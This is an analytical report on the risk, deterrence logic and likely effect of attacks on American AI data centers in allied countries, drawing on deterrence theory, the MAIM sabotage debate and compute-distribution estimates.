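# Attacks on American AI Data Centers in Allied Countries: Escalation, Deterrence and Protection

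## Why would a rival strike data centers in an allied country?

Artificial intelligence depends on data centers, which are large buildings that house computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. The United States leads the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and their development, and American companies keep some of the data centers this requires in Japan, Europe and the Gulf. A rival that wanted to weaken or coerce the United States might attack those foreign sites, expecting a milder response than an attack on American soil would bring. In March 2026, Iran hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history.

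### Compute, and why companies build it abroad

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. In training, large numbers of chips work together on one long job, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, either to answer users or to do research on the next one.

AI data centers are far denser and use far more power than ordinary ones, according to figures from the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy at West Point. A conventional company data center might draw twenty megawatts, as much as fifteen to twenty thousand American homes. A rack of ordinary processors uses five to fifteen kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can use more than a hundred. The largest training clusters hold over 100,000 chips, and a single training run may soon need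 a gigawatt, enough for a city.

Most of this construction happens at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives several reasons for building abroad. A grid connection takes years in some parts of the United States, although the country still supplies power to new sites faster than most. Permits and environmental reviews add delay. Local opposition over electricity prices, water and land is growing, and some counties have already stopped new construction. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and plenty of capital from their sovereign wealth funds. The capital is especially important because several AI developers depend on private funding.

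Another reason to build abroad is to be close to users, which lets models answer them faster but isn't necessary for training. An American company may therefore want an inference site near its customers in Tokyo or Frankfurt, while cheap power and capital would draw a training campus to the Gulf. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia that could put frontier-scale clusters there.

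Allied-hosted compute means data centers in an allied or partner country that serve American AI or cloud companies. That country is the host, and the stronger state that protects it, here the United States, is the patron.

### Deterrence at home and abroad

Deterring an adversary means persuading it that it will be worse off if it acts than if it holds back. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the adversary that the attack would not achieve its aim. For a data center, denial might mean air defenses, or enough spare capacity elsewhere that losing one building would change little.

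The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in 1959, and he noticed that the two kinds of threat have opposite weaknesses. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, sets it out with a formula from another theorist, Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C the attacker's costs, R the damage it expects to suffer and B the benefit it hopes to gain. Punishment promises a large R, but p is generally low, since a defender hesitates to start an exchange that may come back on its own cities. With denial p is high and R is low.

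Suppose, in arbitrary units, that an attacker would gain 10 (B) and that costs and retaliation together (C + R) would come to 40. The formula then predicts deterrence if p is above 20 percent. But it assumes an invader, who loses the prize if the defender fights back successfully. An attacker who destroys a data center keeps B whatever the patron does next, so the condition becomes p(C + R) > B, and p must exceed 25 percent. All else equal, destruction is therefore somewhat harder to deter by punishment than conquest is.

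Location affects p. A state hardly needs to say that it will defend its own territory, but it does need to state a promise to respond on another country's behalf, which is called extended deterrence. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard illustration in "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California, he observed, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. As a "very tentative" approximation, he used the national boundary to separate threats that people believe unspoken from threats that a government has to work to make believable. Most of the chapter is about how governments make such threats believable, chiefly by giving up their own options to back down.

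McCallion (2025), in *Grand strategy*, adds that extended deterrence weakens when the fate of the protected country is not vital to its protector. McCallion writes for Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants fewer American commitments, but Schelling would probably have agreed on this point. An American data center abroad fits the California and France example badly because it is American property, perhaps with American staff, on foreign soil, and it serves the host country's banks and hospitals as well as American firms. How much of the credibility of homeland defense extends to such property is an open question.

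### Slowing American AI before it becomes decisive

A rival might attack for any of three reasons, and its reason would affect which targets it chose and when it struck. The most dramatic is fear of where American AI is heading.

Many people in the field expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Some also expect that it would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains as an edge that would let the holder take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. A state that thinks its rival is about to gain such an edge has a reason to fight while it still can. The reason is strongest if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state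 to reach AGI would get this advantage, but the belief alone can start a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting lead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this fear. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give one state a monopoly on power. Rival states therefore watch one another's projects, and if one makes a bid for dominance, the others will sabotage its project before it is finished. Because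 each state expects this, none makes the bid. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, since states threaten to break the dangerous project itself rather than to retaliate after an attack, as they do under mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage escalates in steps, from espionage to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably prove unnecessary, since quieter means should be enough. A missile strike on a data center in Japan or the Gulf would therefore come late, after a rival had tried the milder steps or given up on them. The choice of country might then matter a good deal. A strike on a host country's territory could look less drastic than the same strike in Virginia,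 even though it would widen the conflict to a new place.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI development, raises a serious objection. Its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts the model. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. Bombs and missiles are also unlikely to stop a project when its chips are spread over many sites. In the tabletop exercises that the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly, though the essay acknowledges that the sample is limited. If a project could bring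 world dominance, the prospect of delay will not deter anyone from pursuing it. The state trying to deter the project must then threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets outside AI, which replaces a fairly stable threat of denial with a far more dangerous threat of punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, maintain the original claim that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. Both sides may be right. MIRI's argument weakens the case that MAIM would produce stability, but it doesn't remove the motive for an attack, because a state that believes it is a few months behind might sacrifice a great deal to gain a few months. The argument does weaken the case for hitting allied-hosted sites in particular. If a rival could hardly slow American AI by striking everywhere, it would achieve less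 by striking only abroad, unless the foreign sites held compute that the companies could not do without.

A rival might also strike a data center by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centers that only run consumer services. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that the American or Chinese government could tell the difference accurately and in time. In its example, American officials see a Chinese stockpile of chips as a sprint to superintelligence when it is really meant for a national cloud service. An inference site near Tokyo could be misread in the same way. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by contrast, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect projects to be fairly visible and fairly easy to sabotage as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

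### Weakening a war effort, or forcing a concession

The other two reasons for an attack do not depend on any belief about superintelligence.

Armed forces increasingly rely on computing that companies own. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense, describes mission-critical capabilities that depend on commercial service contracts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) warns that a power failure or material shortage that halts data center construction could delay the flow of intelligence and targeting data to American commands. A rival already at war might strike a data center for that reason, and Brookings reports that Iranian state media gave a similar reason for the attack in Bahrain. The value of such a target depends on which military work its servers handle that week and hardly at all on total compute, so a modest cloud site near the fighting could be a better target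 than a giant training campus. However, there is little evidence that such a strike would work. FPRI's warning concerns stalled construction, and losing one building would not necessarily cut off intelligence to a command whose data and software can run elsewhere.

An attack can also serve as pressure, hurting the victim to change its decision. Biddle, following Schelling, calls this coercion and separates it from brute force, which takes something away without needing the victim's cooperation. Destroying chips to slow a model, or servers to hamper an air campaign, is brute force. Because coercion leaves the decision to the victim, the attacker has to make a demand the victim can understand, set some deadline, and convince the victim that the pain will stop if it gives in. This is hard even for great powers. According to a review of five studies that Biddle cites, compellence, the use of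 threats or force to make another state do something, succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

Schelling compared coercion to hostage-taking, and a hostage gives leverage only while alive. A coercer would likewise want to damage one or two data centers and leave the rest standing, because its leverage comes from the threat to hit them later. It would look for a site whose loss many people would feel, and would care little whether that site trained frontier models. The Modern War Institute points out that a single hit on a data center harms every organization that relies on it. The coercer might direct its demand at Washington, the company or the host country.

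### The weak-link argument

The claim that allied-hosted compute is the weak link of American AI rests on four premises:

1. The sites matter to American AI.
2. The rival can reach them.
3. The United States would respond more mildly than to an attack on its own territory.
4. The rival's gain exceeds the risk that remains.

Of these conditions, the rival's ability to reach a data center seems the easiest to grant. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* notes that data centers cannot move and that technology companies have no air defenses of their own. Reach still varies with the rival and the host country, and a rival that can hit a site once may not be able to keep it out of service.

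How much the first premise matters depends on the attacker's purpose. A rival that wants to slow American AI needs foreign sites to hold a large and hard-to-replace share of the compute used for frontier development. A rival that wants to hamper a military campaign only needs to hit a data center the campaign relies on. An attack meant to coerce could make sense even if the premise is false, if someone in Washington or the host's capital minds the loss enough to bargain.

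The third premise applies Schelling's point about California and France to property that belongs partly in each category. It doesn't establish the fourth premise, though people who accept the third tend to assume it does. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 against costs and retaliation of 40, an attack pays only if the chance of retaliation is below 25 percent. Suppose a rival puts that chance at 90 percent for a strike on Virginia and 50 percent for the same strike on a host country. Retaliation is much less likely in the host country, but the attack still would not pay because 50 percent is above the threshold.

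## Is striking a host less risky than striking the United States?

In 1966, Schelling argued that if American aircraft were fighting a war in Asia from bases in an allied country and the enemy attacked those bases, Washington would almost certainly not treat it like an attack on bases in Hawaii or California. A foreign base is comparable to an American data center abroad, since both are American assets on another country's soil. If anything, the base has the stronger claim to protection because soldiers are stationed there. Schelling's argument therefore supports a rival's expectation that striking a data center abroad would bring a milder response than an attack on American soil, but it doesn't show that the response would be mild enough to make the strike worthwhile.

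### Why promises to protect others are hard to believe

Fear of retaliation restrains a state less when its own territory is attacked, since it will then fight almost regardless of the consequences. Schelling remarked that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had stayed up all night recalculating whether that was the right policy. Declaring war over Poland in 1939, by contrast, was a deliberate choice. An adversary that strikes a host country can hope the United States will choose not to fight, especially if the only American loss is a building.

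Schelling thought geography gave the American homeland an unusually clear boundary. A war in Central Europe could spill into Soviet territory by degrees, through hot pursuit or a stray bombing raid, but no local war overseas could reach Massachusetts that way. An attacker who hits Virginia knows that it has crossed that boundary and that Washington knows it too. A drone that hits a server hall in a region where drones are already flying does not cross such a clear boundary.

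Schelling also noticed that governments partly choose where to face this problem. The United States could not move Quemoy, an island that Taiwan's government held just off the Chinese coast, to California, but it can choose where to put its weapons. A government might keep weapons at home, so that attacking them looks riskier, or put them abroad, so that a fight over them stays away from its own cities. The same choice exists for a data center until construction begins.

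Schelling's remedy was for the patron to give up its chance to back down. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, calls this "tying hands." The American garrison in West Berlin is the best-known case. Its roughly 7,000 troops could not have stopped the Soviet army, but, as Schelling put it, they could die, and after that no president could have failed to respond. Strategists call such a force a tripwire.

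Loopholes in a defense commitment can let governments avoid acting on it. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could interpret their obligations as not requiring them to knock it down, and they did. A promise to defend a host country could be avoided in a similar way if officials can argue that it covered the country's territory and people but not a company's servers.

### Does backing down in one place weaken promises elsewhere?

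Schelling also answered the doubters by arguing that the United States was committed in so many places because its threats depended on one another. It had to react in Berlin, or the Soviets would not believe that it would react anywhere else. If Washington gave up California and then fought for Texas, he argued, the Soviets could claim they had been misled, because the loss of California had taught them that Texas was available. By this reasoning, a data center in Bahrain is worth more to Washington than its chips, because rivals elsewhere would draw conclusions from its loss.

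Many politicians believe that backing down in one crisis makes a state's later threats less credible, but the evidence is mixed. *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) examines German decision making in the crises of the 1930s, when Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Hitler. Press found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favored the Allies, and dismissed them once it favored Germany. If reputation worked as Schelling thought, German leaders should have taken each concession as a sign that the next threat was empty. Press's 2005 book, *Calculating Credibility*, reached a similar conclusion about the Cold War. The two positions are usually called "past actions" theory, which bases credibility on a state's record, and "current calculus" theory, which bases it on the state's power to carry out the threat and its interest in the dispute (HuffPost).

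Later statistical work suggests otherwise. In military disputes from 1816 to 2001, a country that had given way without fighting was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge the next year as a country that had not given way for a decade. That comparison accounts for how often each country got into disputes. Bystanders seem to learn too, but less, since the increase drops to about 60 percent when the country that won the earlier dispute is left out. The effect also depends heavily on what the dispute was about. Giving way over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely. Giving way over other issues had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect could be due to chance.

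These findings may be compatible, because Press studied leaders in the middle of crises, when they argue mostly about the latest news and may already have absorbed an opponent's record into their general sense of what it cares about. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister concluded from British behavior over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not use force. Records that begin with the invasion would contain little of this reasoning. The foreign minister was wrong. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands, so an attacker probably shouldn't count on a mild response just because the target is far from the defender's capital.

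A skeptic writing in War on the Rocks accepts that America's record probably influences its adversaries but denies that Washington must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, finds that scholars increasingly agree that reputation matters but are still working out when.

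A weaker version of Schelling's claim seems about right: rivals learn most about how a state will respond from how it responded in similar cases. If the United States ignored a strike on a data center, it would mainly invite more strikes on data centers, above all from the same attacker. Rivals would learn less about whether the United States would fight for Tokyo. Washington therefore has a reason to respond beyond the value of the building, though a smaller one than Schelling supposed.

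Leaders may also act out of concern for their reputations, whether or not the scholars are right that reputation matters. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* cites an interview with Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in President Trump's first term, about his decision to attack Iran in 2026. Critics had faulted him for promising to back Iranian protesters and then doing nothing, and Schadlow thought this had stayed in the back of his mind. A rival estimating the chance of retaliation has to consider that a president may feel he has something to prove.

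### Widening a war to new places

Vertical escalation makes a conflict more intense, for example through heavier weapons or more sensitive targets, while horizontal escalation spreads it to new places. *Horizontal Escalation* (Fitzsimmons, 2019) describes how the Pentagon considered escalating horizontally itself around 1980. After the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American planners feared a Soviet thrust into Iran that they might not be able to stop there. A secret staff paper examined ten ways to hit back elsewhere, including strikes on Cuba, naval blockades and support for insurgents in Soviet client states. Walter Slocombe, a senior official, wrote that the feasible options, such as hitting Cuba, wouldn't matter enough to change Soviet behavior in Iran, and that Washington couldn't count on an option that would matter, such as a Chinese attack on the Soviet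 Union.

The Reagan administration liked the idea better. In February 1982 the Department of Defense told Congress that the best deterrent in the Persian Gulf was the prospect of fighting American forces there and the prospect that "we might carry the war to other arenas." It added the condition that, to offset an enemy's attack, a counteroffensive should hit something about as important to the enemy as what the enemy was attacking.

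Joshua Epstein challenged this condition in 1983, in an article subtitled "Sour Notes of a Recurrent Theme." By Fitzsimmons's account, Epstein accepted that a second front might serve to punish the Soviets, seize something as compensation or a bargaining chip, or divert Soviet forces. But he argued that its power to compel depended on how much Moscow valued the target. Easy targets were unlikely to matter much to Moscow, and attacking the ones it valued highly carried the greatest risk of a wider war. Planners would also have to guess what the Kremlin valued, which was uncertain in peacetime and liable to change once fighting began. The operation would also use up forces needed on the main front.

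Fitzsimmons tested the idea on a modern hypothetical case that nearly mirrors an attack on American data centers abroad. In it, Russia has seized territory in the Baltic states, and the United States considers striking Russian forces in Syria in response. The strikes would require few resources, and the risk of escalation would be modest, largely because Syria is clearly separate from Russia. But they would achieve little, because Russia has much less at stake in Syria than in the Baltic.

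Epstein's trade-off is mostly good news for American data centers abroad. If a foreign site is an easy target because Washington doesn't care much about it, destroying it won't hurt Washington much either. The trade-off could fail, however, and leave a valuable site poorly protected, if American companies put something vital to frontier AI abroad while the public and the government still think of it as a foreign building.

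Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that widening a war helps the weaker side. A weaker state can't win head-on, so it multiplies the places at risk and draws other governments, industries and publics into the conflict (Pape, 2026, *Why escalation favours Iran*). It needs endurance more than battlefield victories. In the war that began in February 2026, Iran hit or aimed at targets in at least nine countries, most of which hosted American forces, and so made it politically damaging to be a host. Pape (2026), in *Escalation trap visible in Gulf conflict* for the newspaper China Daily, adds that the stronger side then has more and more to defend.

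Pape's two historical cases fit the argument less well than the Gulf does, because neither Hanoi nor Belgrade was trying to punish a third country for hosting Americans. In the Tet Offensive of 1968, communist forces attacked more than a hundred cities and towns in South Vietnam, which was already at war. In 1999 Serbia answered NATO's bombing by driving Albanians out of Kosovo, then one of its own provinces, and gave in after 78 days. All of his examples also concern a state that was already under American bombardment and so had less to lose. They are weak evidence about a state at peace with the United States, or about a power such as China that has much more to protect.

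### The attacker's sum

The earlier condition for deterring a rival that wants to destroy something, turned around, gives the attacker's sum. An attack pays if

B > p × C

where B and p are the gain and the chance of serious retaliation, as before, and C now stands for everything that the retaliation would cost the attacker. The numbers in the table are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities, and only their relative sizes matter.

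| Target | B | p | C | Expected cost (p × C) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site in the United States | 10 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | −80 |
| Site in a host country | 2 | 0.3 | 30 | 9 | −7 |
| Host site as valuable as the American one | 10 | 0.3 | 30 | 9 | +1 |
| Host site, retaliation very unlikely | 2 | 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Host site, retaliation likely to be mild | 2 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
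| Host site, three smaller changes together | 4 | 0.2 | 15 | 3 | +1 |

In the first two rows, the attacker ends up 7 behind if it strikes the host and 80 behind if it strikes the United States. The host is by far the better target, but striking it is still a mistake because the attacker would stay at zero by doing nothing.

Only a fairly large change in any one number would reverse the result. With the gain at 2 and the cost at 30, the chance of retaliation would have to fall below about 7 percent. With the chance at 30 percent, the cost would have to fall below about 6.7, or the gain rise above 9. But the effects of smaller changes multiply when they all favor attacking. In the last row, the gain doubles, the cost halves, and the chance of retaliation drops by a third, which together make the attack worthwhile, though none of these changes would do so alone.

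The third row is the most troubling because the American response is the same as before, and the only change is that a site abroad is now as valuable as the ones at home. A rival's beliefs could have the same effect. The table scores doing nothing as zero, but a state that expects American AI to lead to its own subjugation thinks it will lose a great deal by waiting, and any loss the attack would avert counts toward B. The motive for preventive war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe therefore raises B.

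C is an average, so it can hide a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose that the attacker loses 10 from retaliation in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth retaliation grows into a war and the attacker loses 210. The average is 30, and 21 of that comes from the unlikely war. A leader who ignores the possibility of war will put C at 10 and the expected loss at 3, which is close enough to a gain of 2 that a little optimism about anything else would lead the leader to attack.

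The chance of retaliation is no easier to judge. Schelling wrote that a commitment is less a policy than a prediction of what a government will do, and sometimes the government itself can't make that prediction. In May 1950, nobody could have said with confidence whether the United States would fight for South Korea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had given a speech that left South Korea outside the American defense perimeter, although Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that the speech influenced the communist side. Whoever decided on the invasion apparently expected a mild response, but a major war followed. The chance also differs by host. Schelling doubted that the United States could ever identify itself with Pakistan as it did with Britain, however many treaties it signed, and a rival would presumably estimate a different chance for Japan than for a Gulf monarchy.

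### What makes a host more dangerous to hit

An attack on a data center in Japan, unlike one in Virginia, injures a second country besides the United States. The host may shoot back, open its bases to American aircraft or cut off trade. If there is a 40 percent chance that it responds in a way that inflicts a loss of 10 on the attacker, the attacker's expected loss rises by 4, from 9 to 13, which makes even the site worth 10 a bad target again. Iran's strikes infuriated its Arab neighbors, according to CSIS's *Iran’s War Strategy*. But a frightened host might also urge Washington to hold back, or refuse it the use of bases, which would lower p instead of adding to the attacker's loss. Pape thinks Iran was aiming for something like this.

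American deaths would raise p more reliably. A data center makes a poor tripwire, because far fewer people work there than on a military base and a strike might kill none of them. But the attacker can't be sure who is in the building or where the debris will fall. If Americans die, a president would find it much harder not to respond than if the strike had only damaged property, which is also why the Berlin garrison was effective.

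Nearby American bases add to the danger. Officers who see missiles heading for a city with both a data center and an American air base can't wait to learn which is the target. They may mistake the strike for the start of an attack on American forces and respond accordingly. The strike in Fitzsimmons's Syrian example would be hard to mistake for the start of an attack on Russia's nuclear forces or leaders, but a strike on a data center a few miles from a major base would be much easier to misread.

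Even without a base nearby, the rival and Washington may misread each other. The rival may intend a limited message that Washington takes as the first move of a larger war. In the autumn of 1950 China seriously tried to warn the United States that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. The Americans missed, misunderstood or disbelieved the warning, and sent their troops toward the Chinese border in a badly exposed position. A strike on a data center would be at least as hard to interpret. CSIS classes Iran's spread of the war to new countries as horizontal escalation, and its choice of more sensitive targets, including data centers, as vertical escalation. A rival that hits a data center in a country that was at peace escalates in both ways at once, and can't count on Washington to respond only to the milder one.

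### A first strike in peacetime and an added target in war

All of this assumes that the rival starts from peace. If it is already at war with the United States, it already faces much of the retaliation that a strike would bring, so it has to consider how much more attacking another target would add.

Suppose that the war has already raised the chance of serious retaliation to 90 percent, and that the attacker would lose 30 if it happened. Hitting a host's data center can raise that chance by ten percentage points at most. If it adds five, the extra expected loss is 1.5, so a gain of 2 makes the strike worthwhile. The gain may also be larger than in peacetime if the enemy is using the servers in its campaign.

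But the United States may have been holding back. If the strike provokes harsher retaliation and the loss is 40 instead of 30, the expected loss rises from 27 to 36, and the strike is a mistake again. Such restraint is common even in violent wars. Two weeks into the 2026 war, Iran had already lost its supreme leader but still had something valuable to lose. The United States then bombed Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal, possibly because Iran was trying to mine the Strait of Hormuz.

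Iran's record suggests that its restraint depends heavily on the stakes of a war. CSIS describes Iran's clashes with Israel in April and October 2024, and the twelve-day war of June 2025, as short, limited exchanges with a choreographed end. In 2026, when the opening strikes killed the supreme leader and the survival of the regime was in question, Iran hit nine countries within a day, with many of the same weapons. Iran is only one case, though, and it had signaled before the 2026 war that it would not repeat the restraint of 2025, so the stakes may not fully explain the change.

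None of these factors reduces the risk of a first strike in peacetime. The attacker would face the full retaliation and also lose the benefits of peace, such as trade. Its strike could also easily be misread. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) find some indication that international crises are most volatile in their early stages, because in many cases neither side clearly knows the other's red lines or how the other will read its actions. War also creates confusion, and Posen (1982) warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War* that the pressures of a major conventional war could push leaders into decisions they neither intended nor wanted. A rival that is already fighting would therefore risk less by adding a foreign data center to its targets than by starting a war with such a strike, but the added risk may still be large.

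A rival whose main fear is American AI would want to act before the technology matured. If no war had broken out by then, it would face the full consequences of attacking in peacetime. An attack could then make sense only if the rival expected to gain a great deal, which depends on how much of the compute used for frontier AI is outside the United States.

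## Would losing foreign data centers slow American frontier AI?

Losing foreign data centers would probably slow American frontier AI by weeks, and by less than three months even if a rival somehow destroyed every AI data center outside the United States and China. That estimate depends on where the chips are, who uses them and how fast companies add new ones. It could be badly wrong for a single company, or if the attack also scared off those who fund new chips.

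### Where the chips are

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026 and about 10 percent was in China, which leaves about 18 percent for everywhere else.

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains why customs records can help show where AI computing power is located. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining each chip to its memory in a finished unit, so nearly all of them cross a border on the way to a data center. In principle, an analyst can follow the shipments through the countries where manufacturers build the chips into servers, subtract what each country sends on, and add what it makes itself. The analyst must then convert chips into computing power,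 which matters a good deal for China because it has nearly a fifth of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the difference as a sign of smuggling. Some compute that appears to have stayed in a third country may therefore be in China, which would make the 18 percent slightly too high.

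Figures for Europe and Japan are rougher. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, gives the European Union less than 5 percent of frontier AI compute and all other countries except the United States and China a combined 5 percent. Its American and Chinese shares match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so the two probably draw on similar data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted only known machines, which made up 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. It described Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal in AI supercomputers, although all three were strong in the older kind of supercomputer. The Gulf's share is harder to estimate because its largest projects are still under construction.

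The share of compute outside the United States and China may be shrinking. 何 reports that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. If China took its usual tenth, only about 12 percent went elsewhere.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is close to the share located in the United States, but only by coincidence, since American hyperscalers commonly build in other countries, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out.

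Knowing who owns a data center isn't enough to know who uses it, because most frontier developers rent their computing power. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialized cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google. The chips in a Microsoft data center in Frankfurt might serve OpenAI one month and a German carmaker the next.

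Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent. The compute these five didn't use went to smaller developers, to the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media, and to models for images, biology and robotics. The estimate is tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which don't disclose how they divide their chips.

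The computing power that frontier developers use seems to be mostly in the United States. Analysts often measure it in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. By that measure, Anthropic had perhaps a million or more chips in total, with about 500,000 on one Amazon campus in Indiana. xAI's main sites are in Memphis, Tennessee. The sites that Epoch AI lists as recent record holders for computing power, from Google's in Nebraska to Microsoft's in Atlanta, are all American. A rival trying to stop the largest known training clusters would therefore have to attack the United States itself.

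### What companies plan to build abroad

That could change. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists very large projects in several other countries. The last column of the table compares each country's biggest announced campus with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The comparison is based on an assumed capacity of 946 megawatts for Colossus 2.

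| Country | Announced campuses | Biggest campus relative to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | 5.3 times |
| India | 3 GW, 1 GW, 1 GW | 3.2 times |
| South Korea | 3 GW, 1 GW | 3.2 times |
| Canada | 2.4 GW, 1.2 GW | 2.5 times |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW, 1 GW, 1 GW | 1.6 times |
| Brazil | 1.5 GW, 1 GW | 1.6 times |
| Japan | Several hundred megawatts per site | Smaller |

Announced sites may not be built as planned, and the American sites are growing too. Stargate UAE, the campus under construction for OpenAI, is due to start at a little over one gigawatt, with a goal of eventually reaching five. The power capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every ten months. If it kept that pace from the assumed 946 megawatts in September 2026, it would reach five gigawatts around September 2028, so the Emirati campus would hold the record only if it were finished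 by then.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) argues that the Gulf probably would never have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers. The Gulf states produce only about 2 percent of world GDP, and their workforces and electricity systems are smaller than those of the United States, Europe or the rest of Asia. The analysis also cites a researcher who found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States, whereas Brookings gives cheap energy as a reason to build there. Access to Gulf investors may explain more of the construction than energy prices do.

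Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have 21 gigawatts by 2031, and that countries outside Europe, the United States and China will have a combined share of around 11 percent by the end of the decade. If both forecasts hold, the foreign share will stay roughly the same, but it will be spread over more countries, with more of it on very large campuses.

### How long the delay would last

Suppose an attack destroys a fraction f of existing compute, and capacity otherwise grows by a factor g each year. Right after the attack, 1 − f of the old capacity is left. After t years of growth there is (1 − f) × gᵗ, and setting this equal to the old level gives

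t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For g, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is the growth of additions, but total capacity grows at about the same rate once additions have been growing steadily for a while. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth of capacity at 2.6-fold over a recent year, and Epoch's work on frontier developers has the world's stock roughly tripling in 2025.

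| Share destroyed | Delay if g = 2 | Delay if g = 2.5 | Delay if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 27 days | 20 days | 17 days |
| 10 percent | 56 days | 42 days | 35 days |
| 18 percent | 105 days | 79 days | 66 days |

At the current rate, then, losing all 18 percent would cost about 2.6 months, and losing 5 percent about 20 days.

The formula treats all compute as interchangeable and assumes that the attack happens all at once and does not change the growth rate. It also makes growth proportional to the compute that survives, which is somewhat pessimistic because chip factories set the pace of growth and would keep producing as before. If as many new chips arrived as without the attack, the world would return to its old level about 2.2 months after losing 18 percent of its compute. A year after the attack, the missing chips would amount to only about 7 percent of the capacity the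 world would otherwise have had, a lag of about one month.

The 18 percent figure overstates the American loss. It includes chips that belong to foreign companies and governments or serve foreign customers, and it covers countries that the United States has no commitment to defend. It also counts every site from Canada to Brazil to India, and no country is likely to try to destroy them all short of a world war.

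The total should exclude Chinese compute, which does nothing for American developers, and this correction lengthens the estimated delay. If every chip outside the United States and China served American companies, they would lose 18 out of 90, or a fifth, and the delay would be 2.9 months. If half of those chips did, they would lose 9 out of 81, and the delay would be about 47 days. The true proportion isn't known, but half may be too high because so much compute goes to uses other than frontier AI.

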